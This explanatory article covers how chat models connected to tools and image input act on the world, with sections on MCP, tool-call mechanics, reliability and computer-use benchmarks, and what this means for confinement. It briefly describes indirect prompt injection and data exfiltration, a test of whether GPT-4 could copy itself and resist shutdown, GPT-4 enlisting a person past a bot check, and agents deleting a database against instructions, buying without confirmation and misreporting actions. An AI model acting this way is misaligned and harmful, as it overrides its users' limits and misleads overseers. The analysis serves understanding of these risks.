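# Whether chat models with image input and tools can act on the world, and what this means for confining AI systems

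## What "acting on the world" and "confinement" mean for a chat model

A chat model is a neural network that takes a conversation as input and produces the next message. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Most current chat models accept images as well as text, and companies connect them to search engines, email accounts, code runners and payment services. Confinement, also called boxing or containment, is an older idea from the study of AI risk. It means running a powerful AI system with limited input and output channels, so that it can affect only what its operators allow. A model that can only write seems less confined when its text can make connected software send an email or delete a database.

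### The model by itself

In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a model is a learned function from a context *c* to an output *y*, where the context may hold text, images or video. One call to a model is then just

*y* = M(*c*)

The function runs once, returns its output and stops. The output might be a line of code that would delete a folder, or a sentence ordering a bank to pay someone, but it is only text in a computer's memory until something else acts on it. OpenAI explains in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that, out of the box, language models can only "emit text", and that another process is needed to follow the instructions in that text.

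That other process can be a program or a person who reads the answer and does what it recommends. Every chat product has at least one such person, the user. A chat model cannot act, in the narrow sense that the function has no effects beyond its output, but a chat model in use can affect the world through the programs and people that act on that output.

### Harness, environment and delegator

A harness is ordinary software that feeds a model inputs, reads its outputs and carries out the actions they name. A familiar example is Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software. Its documentation, which *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The harness determines what input the model receives, where the system keeps its notes, when the system stops, and which tools the model may use. A tool is an outside function,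 such as a web search or a payment service, that the harness runs when the model's output calls for it. An agent is a model in a harness that lets it act, receive the result and act again towards a goal.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of the literature up to the end of August 2026, argue that neither the model nor the harness is the right thing to study alone. Their unit is the configured system

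S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model and H the harness. E is the environment, meaning the files, accounts, websites or machines in which an action has its consequences. U is the delegator, the user or institution that sets the objective and grants the authority to pursue it. In their summary, "the model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes". People who feel the consequences without having delegated anything stand outside the four letters, and Zhu and Cai ask for separate ways for them to complain and obtain a remedy.

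Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives an example that illustrates these parts. An employee asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. The model transcribes each photo and picks out the amount and the vendor. The harness may include a rule to flag anything over a hundred dollars. The company's expense system is part of the environment, and the employee is the delegator. Without tools, Anthropic writes, "Claude can read the receipt but not file it." Anthropic divides the system a little differently, treating tools as a separate component and not including a delegator, but the difference doesn't affect what follows.

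Zhu and Cai attribute agency to the whole configuration, because an operator can give broad credentials to a weak model or withhold all authority from one that reasons very well. They also point to SWE-agent, a coding agent that gives a language model a purpose-built set of commands for searching and editing a code repository. The original study found that the choice of commands affected how well the system worked, so its score depended on the commands as well as the model. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, while the tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful actions.

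### Reach, access and confinement

Reach is the set of things outside the model that its outputs can change, by any route. It is similar to, but wider than, what Stein calls an agent's action space, the set of actions it can take in the world. Stein holds that tools define the action space, and writes that agents with only reasoning tools "can deceive users, but not act themselves". If a deceived user wires money to a stranger, the transfer is within the model's reach but outside its action space.

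The words "by whatever route" matter for software too. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can access a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool. It can also do so through a browser tool with the user's login, or through a code runner that holds the right access tokens. If an administrator switches off the Drive tool, ChatGPT may still be able to access the files through the other tools.

Read access is permission to obtain information from a system, and write access is permission to change it. Stein's study makes a similar distinction between perception tools, which read data, and action tools, which modify something external, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Reasoning tools, which fall between the two, only analyse.

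Reading and writing are hard to separate fully, because fetching a page can send information out, and the text on the page can lead a model to act elsewhere. OpenAI's first browsing plugin could send only GET requests, which fetch pages, so it could not submit forms. OpenAI said only that this "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain risks. One remaining risk is that a request sends the page's address to an outside server, and a model can write text into that address. Reading also exposes the model to text written by outsiders. A web page or an email may contain instructions planted for the model to follow (an indirect prompt injection), and if the model has write access somewhere else, it can carry them out there.

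A system is confined when its reach, R, lies inside A, the set of things its operators mean to let it affect. A product's permission settings describe A, but they don't show R, which depends on network cables, passwords, software bugs and the people who read the output. The definition puts no limit on the size of A, so an operator who allows everything meets it without confining anything. An oracle, a system built only to answer questions, is at the strict end of the range.

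### March 2023

These distinctions became practical over nine days in March 2023. On 14 March OpenAI announced GPT-4, a model that takes text and images as input and returns text. OpenAI's *GPT-4* announcement describes image input as a research preview that the company was preparing with a single partner, and ChatGPT subscribers got only the text version. On 23 March the company announced plugins, its name at the time for third-party tools connected to ChatGPT. Image input reached paying ChatGPT users only after another announcement on 25 September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023). People who remember ChatGPT gaining sight and tools together are merging two releases six months apart. OpenAI added to the confusion by likening the plugins, not the image input, to "eyes and ears".

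The first ChatGPT plugins came from a dozen companies, including Expedia, Instacart, Klarna and Zapier. Zapier's plugin connected to some 5,000 other applications, including Gmail, according to New Atlas' *ChatGPT can now access the internet and run the code it writes*. OpenAI added a browser and a Python interpreter, and kept the interpreter behind a firewall with no internet connection. Before release, OpenAI's red teamers, who try to make a system misbehave, found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions. OpenAI first gave access to a small group from a waitlist, and New Atlas noted that the plugins mostly set up purchases and left the user to click through and pay.

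On LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about AI risk, a post called *ChatGPT plugins the beginning of the end* warned that businesses would soon depend on models that act on their own, and that an outage would then cost too much for anyone to turn back. A commenter wrote that boxing an AI, or confining it, had always been a risky plan because it might escape or someone might let it out, and that OpenAI was now dumping it out of the box from the start.

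Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box*, shared much of the alarm about plugins but noted that they allowed nothing strictly new. Developers could already reach GPT-4 through its API, the interface by which one program calls another, so anyone able to code could run the model in a loop and connect it to whatever they liked. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the model, reports that the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, had combined early versions of GPT-4 with a simple loop that let the model execute code and delegate to copies of itself. The group tested whether such a program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, copy itself and make itself harder to stop. In preliminary tests without fine-tuning, it could not. But the testers had turned a chat model into an agent with a small amount of ordinary software before any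 plugin existed.

Mowshowitz still thought plugins made a difference because they lowered the effort for users who cannot program, rewarded developers for building more connections and encouraged bad habits. OpenAI had also trained the model on when to call a plugin, which outsiders could not easily do. So the API had already determined what GPT-4 could be connected to, while plugins affected how many people would connect it and how well the connection would work. A risk assessment should consider both facts separately.

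### From plugins to agents

By late 2026, connecting models to tools is routine. Public models work as agents in coding tools, browsers and office software, and the standard way to connect them is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which an application offers tools to a model. Stein collected 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over those sixteen months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The study could not observe whether anyone ran a tool after downloading it, and 90% of the downloads were for software work, so the figures are better evidence of the trend than of how much agents do in the rest of the economy. Consumer products have followed. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* covers one new line of agents from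 this autumn, and CBS News's *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026) explains to a general audience the trade-off in giving these agents more access, which lets them do more.

### Three changes that the question runs together

"Can a chat model with images and tools act on the world?" asks about three changes at once.

With image input, the context *c* in the notation above now contains pixels, and the output is still text. When OpenAI brought image input to ChatGPT, its examples were working out why a grill would not start and planning dinner from what was in a fridge. The user took the photograph, read the answer, and did the repair or the cooking.

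Letting the model call tools changes the harness and the part of the environment that the harness can reach. This doesn't require image input, since ChatGPT's first plugins worked from text alone. The access the model gains depends on the tool, from read access through a search engine to write access to somebody's money through a payment service.

Acting on the world can mean that a model's outputs take effect without a person in between. This depends on who has to agree before the harness runs a tool, which can change even if the tools stay the same. Stein treats this as a separate property, autonomy, which comes from how someone has configured the system. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri check with the user at most steps. Claude Code asks before each action by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic's chat products also let people set permissions for each action, so they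 can allow Claude to read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation.

How often a person stands between a model and its actions is only partly known. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls made through the company's API. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Both figures rely on Claude's own classifications of Anthropic's customer traffic, and being in the loop "in some way" can mean much less than approving each step. In Claude Code, new users let the program run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving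 every action to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be right, but interrupting after an email has been sent can't undo it. Approving each step has weaknesses too, since a task with dozens of steps produces dozens of prompts, and Anthropic concedes that users sometimes stop paying attention to them.

With these changes separated, we still need to ask how much each adds to a model's reach, and how much reach affects whether confinement can work. The answer to the first question is least obvious for image input, which changes what the model takes in but not the kind of output it produces. On the second, people who believe a capable enough system could talk its way out through a text window will think plugins changed little, while those who believe text on a screen is nearly harmless until a machine executes it will think plugins changed almost everything.

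## How a tool call turns text into an action

A tool call is text in a format that the harness recognises as a request to run something. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a tutorial for programmers, builds a working agent in fewer than 350 lines of ordinary code without changing the model.

### Booking a table

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant to book a table for two at a restaurant called Lucca, on Friday 11 December at half past seven. The assistant's developer has connected it to a booking service. Before the model runs, the harness places a description of the booking tool in the context, beside the user's message. In MCP's format it might look like this:

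```json
{
  "name": "book_table",
  "description": "Book a restaurant table. Returns a code.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "restaurant": { "type": "string" },
      "date": { "type": "string" },
      "time": { "type": "string" },
      "party_size": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["restaurant", "date", "time", "party_size"]
  }
}
```

This is the tool's documentation, and the model has nothing else to go on, because the code behind the tool never enters the context. The model runs once. Its output is a request instead of a reply to the user:

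```json
{
  "name": "book_table",
  "arguments": {
    "restaurant": "Lucca",
    "date": "2026-12-11",
    "time": "19:30",
    "party_size": 2
  }
}
```

Nothing has happened at Lucca yet. If the harness printed this text on the screen and stopped, there would be no booking.

The harness now looks for a tool with that name. It may also check that the party size is a whole number, ask the user to confirm, or refuse. The tutorial's program checks only that the tool exists. If the request passes, the harness sends a message to the booking service (some required metadata is left out here):

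```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "book_table",
    "arguments": {
      "restaurant": "Lucca",
      "date": "2026-12-11",
      "time": "19:30",
      "party_size": 2
    }
  }
}
```

The world changes when the service acts on this message and writes the reservation into its database. From then on nobody else can have the table, and undoing the booking takes another action. The service replies:

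```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Booked. Code K7Q2." }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The harness adds this result to the context and runs the model again. If *c*₁ is the first context, *y*₁ the model's request and *r*₁ the result, the second context is

*c*₂ = *c*₁ + *y*₁ + *r*₁

where + means joining the texts end to end. The model keeps nothing between runs, so the harness has to send everything each time. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, call the harness "a versatile automatic prompt engineer" for this reason. On the second run the model's output is an ordinary sentence telling the user that the table is booked. The harness finds no tool call in it, shows it to the user and stops. A longer task goes round the same loop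 many times.

The tutorial also shows that a model's text may not match the facts. Its author asked Mistral Small, a fairly small model, for the current temperature without naming a room. On some runs the model asked which room, and on others it filled in "living room". A booking agent could make up a party size in the same way, and the number would pass the check. The temperature tool was not connected to a thermometer and always returned 25, which the model reported as the temperature. A second tool was supposed to turn on the heating but only returned a sentence saying the heat was on, and the model told the user that it had turned on the heat. When the author had this tool return an empty result, the model called it and then told the user that it could not control heating systems. The model's closing message is therefore weak evidence of what happened, and somebody has to check Lucca's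 records to find out whether it has the booking.

### From ReAct to the Model Context Protocol

The loop comes from research that predates ChatGPT's plugins. ReAct, from 2022, had a model alternate between written reasoning, an action and the observation that came back, which let it gather information and revise its plan, as Zhu and Cai describe it. ReAct did this mainly by prompting the model with a few worked examples. Toolformer, from early 2023, addressed how a model could learn which calls are useful and how to use the values they return. It had a model insert trial calls into ordinary text, kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on those.

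OpenAI turned the idea into a product with ChatGPT plugins in March 2023. A plugin's developer supplied a machine-readable specification of the service and a short file with one description for people and another for the model. When a user switched on a plugin, OpenAI put its documentation into the model's context. Simon Willison reported in *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data hosted in Datasette* that he only had to provide a short description and a specification. ChatGPT could already write SQL, the language his plugin used to query databases, so the description only needed to give it some hints.

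In June of that year OpenAI gave developers the same mechanism for their own programs and named it function calling. In an example from OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the model turns a request to email Anya about coffee into a call to a function named send_email, with a recipient and a body. The developer's code runs the function and passes the result back to the model. In *OpenAI*, a short note on the announcement, Willison recognised the ReAct pattern in function calling.

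Every company still had its own format, and every data source needed a separate connector for every application. Ten applications and a hundred services could require a thousand connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service needs only one piece of software, for a total of 110. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* made this case in November 2024. In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the connector inside the user's application. The client requests the server's list of tools, the harness puts their descriptions in the context, and calls go out in the form shown above. Educated Guesswork points out that the model needs no information about MCP for this. If a protocol with a completely different syntax replaced MCP, only the harness would have to change.

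Downloads of the main MCP software libraries had reached almost half a billion a month by July 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's release announcement. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that downloads grew fourfold within the year. Automated systems download such libraries repeatedly, so these figures don't measure the number of users or actions.

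The same announcement introduced the protocol's largest revision so far. Previously, the client and server opened a session and both kept a record of its state. Now each request contains everything the server needs to answer it. If a server has to keep track of something, such as a shopping basket, it returns an identifier that the model must copy into later calls. Anyone with the identifier could then gain access, so the specification calls for servers with user accounts to check the caller's permission on every call.

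Servers could already request input from the user during a call, but only if the connection stayed open. Now the server returns a result marked "input required", and the client collects the answer and sends the call again with the answer attached. Lucca's booking service could use this to have the diner accept a cancellation fee before it records anything. Supabase, a database company, plans to use it to have users confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. Another change puts the tool's name in the header of each web request. A company's gateway can then block a tool by name without reading the rest of the message, so an operator can enforce limits outside both the model and the harness.

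### What the protocol does not guarantee

Human approval is the clearest gap in what the protocol enforces. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call. In internet standards, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. The overview of the previous version, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), used stricter wording, requiring applications to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but it also acknowledged that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". An application that asks the user before every call can send the same messages as one that never asks, so the server cannot tell them apart.

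Zhu and Cai list other things that MCP does not establish: that a tool is safe, that it has only the permissions it needs, that the server is trustworthy, and that a successful call achieved what the user wanted. Any of these could be false for the Lucca booking even if every message is correctly formed. The booking service might be a front for collecting phone numbers. The assistant might have permission to cancel other people's reservations when it only needs to make one. The call might succeed but book a table for the wrong Friday.

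The July revision tightened the rules for logging in to servers, but SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the revision's overall effect as moving critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators. An outsider who knows that a product uses MCP therefore knows its message format but not its security controls, which are in the particular harness, server and network.

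### Why "read-only" is a slippery label

MCP lets a server attach hints to its tools, including one that marks a tool as read-only. A harness might use this hint to skip the confirmation prompt. According to a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, a harness should assume by default that a tool without hints can modify and destroy things. But a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, so the specification requires clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers. For operators who need a guarantee, the protocol's maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing, which means running software in an isolated environment.

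Even an accurate "read-only" label can mislead. It means that the tool leaves the system it reads unchanged, but the tool still has to send a request to someone. When a tool fetches a web page, as OpenAI's first browsing plugin did, whoever runs the site receives the page's address and any text it contains. When a tool runs a search, the search company receives the query. Suppose an assistant with access to a user's medical letters looks up a drug on a pharmacy's website. Even with no attacker involved, the pharmacy's log now shows that someone at that network address asked about the drug, though no other record has changed.

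On some websites, visiting a page can also trigger an action. For example, opening the unsubscribe link in a newsletter can remove the reader from the mailing list, even though the browser has only fetched a page. Under web standards, fetching a page should not have such effects, but sites can still build them in.

It is more useful to ask who receives a tool's requests and what those requests could contain. The answer depends on the other tools in the session. A tool that searches a user's email reveals little if the model has no way to send anything out. The maintainers adopt Willison's term for the dangerous combination, the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If a model has all three, an outsider who plants instructions in a web page or calendar entry may get it to send private data out. A tool that fetches web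 pages supplies the last two by itself, because it brings in outsiders' text and sends out addresses. Adding it to an assistant that already reads private files can extend the assistant's reach considerably, even though both tools are read-only by the usual definition.

The specification recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before sending them, partly to prevent such leaks. This helps when the input is short and the user is paying attention. A network rule that allows only certain addresses doesn't depend on either, though an approved site still receives whatever the model sends it.

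### The 2023 dispute over plugins

Mowshowitz argued that plugins allowed nothing strictly new, because developers already had the API. A commenter called the first version of this argument misinformation. A developer could describe a tool in the prompt, the commenter wrote, but a model that misunderstood the description would keep making the same mistakes. OpenAI had changed the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that it could use plugins, and no user could do that. Mowshowitz corrected the post. He still doubted that the training was a fundamental shift from what careful prompting could achieve, but granted that its practical effect was huge.

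OpenAI's statements by then were ambiguous about whether the model had been trained to use plugins. Its launch post explains that the documentation goes into the prompt, but the post doesn't mention training. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new plugins will deliver real-time stats* quotes OpenAI describing the model as "an intelligent API caller" that works from a specification and a description. The commenter relied on a phrase about an experimental model that knows when and how to use plugins, which isn't in the launch post, although CMSWire (2023) printed a close match. Stephen Wolfram, whose company built one of the first plugins, gave better support for the commenter's claim when he wrote that ChatGPT's training had included when to call on the plugin.

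In June, less than twelve weeks after the plugin launch, OpenAI announced that it had fine-tuned (further trained) new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both to detect when a function was needed and to write a request in the right format. The announcement did not cover the plugin model of March, but it makes the commenter's account of the training very likely. OpenAI also offered the new versions to developers through the API, which ended the advantage the commenter had described.

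The commenter was less accurate about what the model had learned. The commenter thought it had to have memorized individual plugins, because their descriptions could each take up a thousand tokens (word fragments) and would soon fill the context. OpenAI avoided this problem by loading only the descriptions of plugins the user had enabled. Developers have kept to that approach. According to Educated Guesswork, they train models to use tools in general rather than specific tools, so a new tool needs only a description.

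Later models support part of each claim. Mowshowitz was right that connecting a model to things doesn't require its maker's permission, and the point is stronger now than in 2023. The tutorial's agent runs on a model that anyone can download, so there is no API for a company to switch off. But the same tutorial shows that training matters. The version of Google's Gemma that its author tried made no tool calls, and the author suggests using a variant called FunctionGemma instead. Mistral Small could make them, but when the prompt did not explicitly say to use a tool for the heating, the model gave the user general advice about thermostats instead of using the tool it had.

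A developer can replace an assistant's model without changing its tools, so the assistant can suddenly become better at using them while its permissions stay the same. A test showing that the assistant wasn't skilled enough to misuse its tools is out of date once the developer installs a better model.

### Reliability over many steps

How often a request works matters more as tasks grow longer. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the probability that all *k* steps succeed is

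P(all *k* steps succeed) = *p*ᵏ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Raising the success rate of each step from 0.9 to 0.99 turns an agent that usually fails at a ten-step task into one that usually succeeds. An agent with a low success rate can still change a lot, because if it goes wrong at the seventh step, the first six have already taken effect.

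The formula assumes that a failed step ends the task, but the model can often try again. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool that fails can return a message explaining why, for instance that a departure date must be in the future, and the client should pass this to the model so that it can retry. Suppose every error produces such a message and a second attempt also succeeds nine times in ten. The success rate per step then rises from 0.9 to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and the ten-step rate from 35% to 90%. The model doesn't retry if an error produces no message, as when it books the wrong Friday and receives a normal confirmation code.

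The other assumption is independence, and an early benchmark shows how inaccurate it can be. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested models as customer service agents for an online shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks), with a second model playing the customer. The agent had a written policy to follow and tools to read and change a database, and the test compared the final database with the one correct outcome. A company needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time, so the researchers ran tasks repeatedly and introduced pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks.

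Here *k* counts repeated attempts at a whole task and not steps within one. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts in the shop, and its pass^8 was about 25%. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power would give only 2%. The gap arises because pass^*k* applies the formula to each task and then takes the average:

pass^*k* = average over tasks of *p*ₜᵏ

where *p*ₜ is the success rate on task *t*. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 50%. One that solves every task half the time has a pass^8 of 0.4%. Both average 50% on a single attempt. GPT-4o was somewhere in between, with some tasks it nearly always solved. Zhu and Cai warn that correlated failures can make an agent less reliable than the formula predicts. In τ-bench they made it more reliable, because the failures bunched together on the hard tasks. With retries the warning is sound,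 since a second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first.

These scores are from 2024 and don't describe current models, but researchers still use the method. Later versions of τ-bench added technical support for mobile phones, where the agent must guide a customer who also has tools, and then banking and voice calls. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing the chance of succeeding on all three attempts by the chance of succeeding on one, so a fully consistent agent scores 1. GPT-4o's 2024 figures, which cover eight attempts, would give about 0.4.

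*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench from October, reports that even after revisions the original contains tasks that nobody can solve or that have no single right answer, and that its way of combining scores overestimates some models. Yao and colleagues also acknowledged from the start that an agent can pass a task while violating the policy. For example, an agent that returns an item without asking the customer to confirm still leaves the database in the correct state.

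In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) measured reliability more broadly, testing 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks. They checked whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with rephrased instructions and failing tools, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose noticeably more. The study predates this autumn's models.

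Part of that gap may come from how they define consistency. For a task with success rate *p*, the score is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore drops from 1 to 0 in consistency. This definition suits the aim of measuring reliability separately from capability, but the score can improve slowly while pass^*k*, which is closer to what someone delegating a task would care about, improves quickly.

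The 50% time horizon, another common measure that Zhu and Cai also discuss, has risen fast. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. If errors occur at a constant rate, the formula above gives the task length for higher success rates. An agent with a ten-hour horizon would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of about an hour and a half, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes. The conversion is rough because real agents notice and repair some of their errors.

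These averages don't show how severe the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues measure the severity of violations separately and keep it out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still score well on average. The incidents that prompted their work include a coding assistant from the company Replit deleting a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, making a purchase without asking for the required confirmation.

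## What image input adds

Image input by itself changes nothing outside a model. When Operator made its purchase without the user's confirmation, it used screenshots of a web page to choose where to click, and the click bought the goods. Once a harness can act on the model's output, image input lets the model use more software and see the results of its actions. It also gives outsiders another place to plant instructions.

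### How a picture enters the model

Neural networks calculate with vectors, which are lists of numbers. For text, software splits the input into tokens and looks up a vector for each one. For pictures, the usual method goes back to the Vision Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2020. Software cuts the picture into a grid of small squares called patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each pixel has a value for red, green and blue, so a patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. If *x*ᵢ is the list for patch *i*, the network computes

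*v*ᵢ = W*x*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ

The matrix W, learned in training, turns the raw pixel values into a vector the network can use. The vector *q*ᵢ encodes the patch's place in the grid. Without it, the network would have no information about which patches were next to each other.

In many chat models, further layers process these vectors and convert them to the same length as the vectors for words. The language model then receives a single sequence of vectors, some from the picture and others from text. Its attention layers can combine the two because they let each position use information from other positions. When asked about a road sign, for example, the model can use the patches that show the sign.

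Designs vary, and the developers of the largest models publish few details. A screenshot of 1,280 by 720 pixels contains 3,600 patches of the size above, so some systems shrink the picture or merge neighbouring patches to save computation. Either step can erase a decimal point in a spreadsheet, which may cover only two or three pixels.

Image input does not change the form of the model's output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which accept pictures, notes that "Claude outputs text only." A picture may make that text better informed, but it does not add a program or person to act on the text. How much a very capable system could infer from a few images is a separate question, which matters for some arguments about confinement.

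If a chat window automatically loads pictures from web addresses in the model's reply, those requests can send text out, just as a page fetch can. This can happen even if the model accepts only text, because it depends on showing pictures to the user, not on accepting them as input.

### Operating software built for people

The tool calls described so far need a service with an interface for programs. Many applications have no such interface, or one that covers only some of their functions. With computer use, the model can operate these applications through the same windows, menus and buttons that people use.

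Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) illustrates the loop with a small task in Excel for the web. A spreadsheet lists supplies for May and June, and the model has to fill in the June total and save the file. The harness takes a screenshot and adds it to the context. The model reads 130, 52 and 18 in the June column and requests a click at (210, 237), where the empty cell is. The harness moves the pointer there and clicks. The model then requests the keystrokes "200" and Enter, and Excel records the number. A new screenshot shows the completed cell, and the model calls a tool that ends the task. A program with no model in it then opens the saved file and checks that the cell shows 200 and the other cells are unchanged.

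This is the same loop as in the restaurant booking, except that each result is a picture instead of a line of text. The model's request is still text, here the name of an action and two numbers.

Models can operate some graphical software without image input. Many programs provide an accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen, mainly for blind users' screen readers. The GPT-4 agent in WebArena, an early test on copies of shopping, forum and other websites, read pages in this form. But an accessibility tree can be incomplete. Office for the web draws much of its interface as a picture, so a spreadsheet's cells don't appear in the page's source code. The agents in Artificial Analysis' test had no accessibility tree either. Without image input, a model may be unable to use software like this.

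An agent's use of a screen is also harder to control than its API calls. In the previous example, a company's gateway could block a tool by name, but a click at (210, 237) doesn't reveal its purpose, because the same coordinates could be an empty cell in one program and a "Pay now" button in another. To stop payments, a harness has to work out what is on the screen or block the payment site altogether. Zhu and Cai therefore recommend that agents use structured calls where these are good enough and screens only where necessary, with the same permission rules for both. Otherwise, an agent that isn't allowed to call the payment API could open the payment page instead.

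### How well computer use works

Early results were poor. In the original WebArena study from 2023, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of tasks, while people completed 78.24%. OSWorld, from 2024, has 369 tasks in real desktop applications, such as editing a document or changing a setting. The best model completed about 12.2% of them, compared with 72.4% for people. In January 2025, OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, the model behind Operator, reached 38.1% on OSWorld and 58.1% on WebArena. As Zhu and Cai note, OpenAI wrote in its safety document that a model scoring 38.1% was too unreliable for automating an operating system, and it recommended human oversight.

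Agents passed the human score on OSWorld within the next two years. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for the revised test, showed a top score of 90.2% in August. Among models that work only through the screen, without an accessibility tree or code, Claude Fable 5 led with 86.0%, which is the better measure of what image input makes possible.

However, these tasks take a person a median of only about two minutes, and most involve a single application. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder successor, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file a travel claim through an old reimbursement website. It follows a guide in a PDF, matches receipts in an email account to bank transactions, and finds the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email can arrive halfway through and change what the claim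 should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting.

The test gives two scores that news reports can easily confuse. Full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed, and a task has about 27 of them on average. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, uses full completion. The autumn figures below come from Steel.dev, which tracks published results, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

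| System | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Original test, June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Run by Simular, which helped create the test |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | Subset that works without internet access |

The differences in conditions make a ranking unreliable. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% with Opus 4.8's 20.6% would be even more misleading, because the first score gives partial credit and the second counts only finished tasks. The rise from 20.6% to 41.7% is probably a real improvement, though some of it may come from the changes to the tasks and grading.

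Comparing the two scores also shows what unfinished tasks look like. Claude Fable 5.1 received full credit on the 41.7% of tasks that it completed. To reach an average of 77.9%, it must have earned, on the rest,

(77.9 − 41.7) / (100 − 41.7) = 62%

of the available credit. In a live office, such a task could leave behind a claim with the right receipts and the wrong total. The agent has changed things without achieving the goal, so its completion rate understates how much it affects.

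The models have also become faster. In OpenAI's timing simulations, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous best model, which had a lower score. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the new model fills in forms and navigates web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). A faster agent leaves a supervisor less time to notice a wrong click before the next one.

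The best models have little room left to improve on well-defined office work. Artificial Analysis gave agents 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web, and the best models scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Several leading models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. When the company replaced the browser with code tools, which can open the files directly, the top models scored two to three points higher and cost a half to two thirds less.

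Agents also bypass the graphical interface when they can. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, and Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about evenly between those and the graphical interface. High "computer use" scores therefore don't come only from interpreting images.

The main scores leave out much of what would matter on a real account. The websites in OSWorld 2.0 are copies on the researchers' own servers, so agents don't face the anti-bot checks that real sites use. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 got past one of these checks by getting help from a person. The completion score also doesn't count harmful side effects, so the researchers checked for them separately on some tasks. One agent uploaded a software project but exposed a secret access key inside it. Another noticed that the disk had only 398 megabytes free, but still downloaded 372 megabytes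 of audio and used up the storage.

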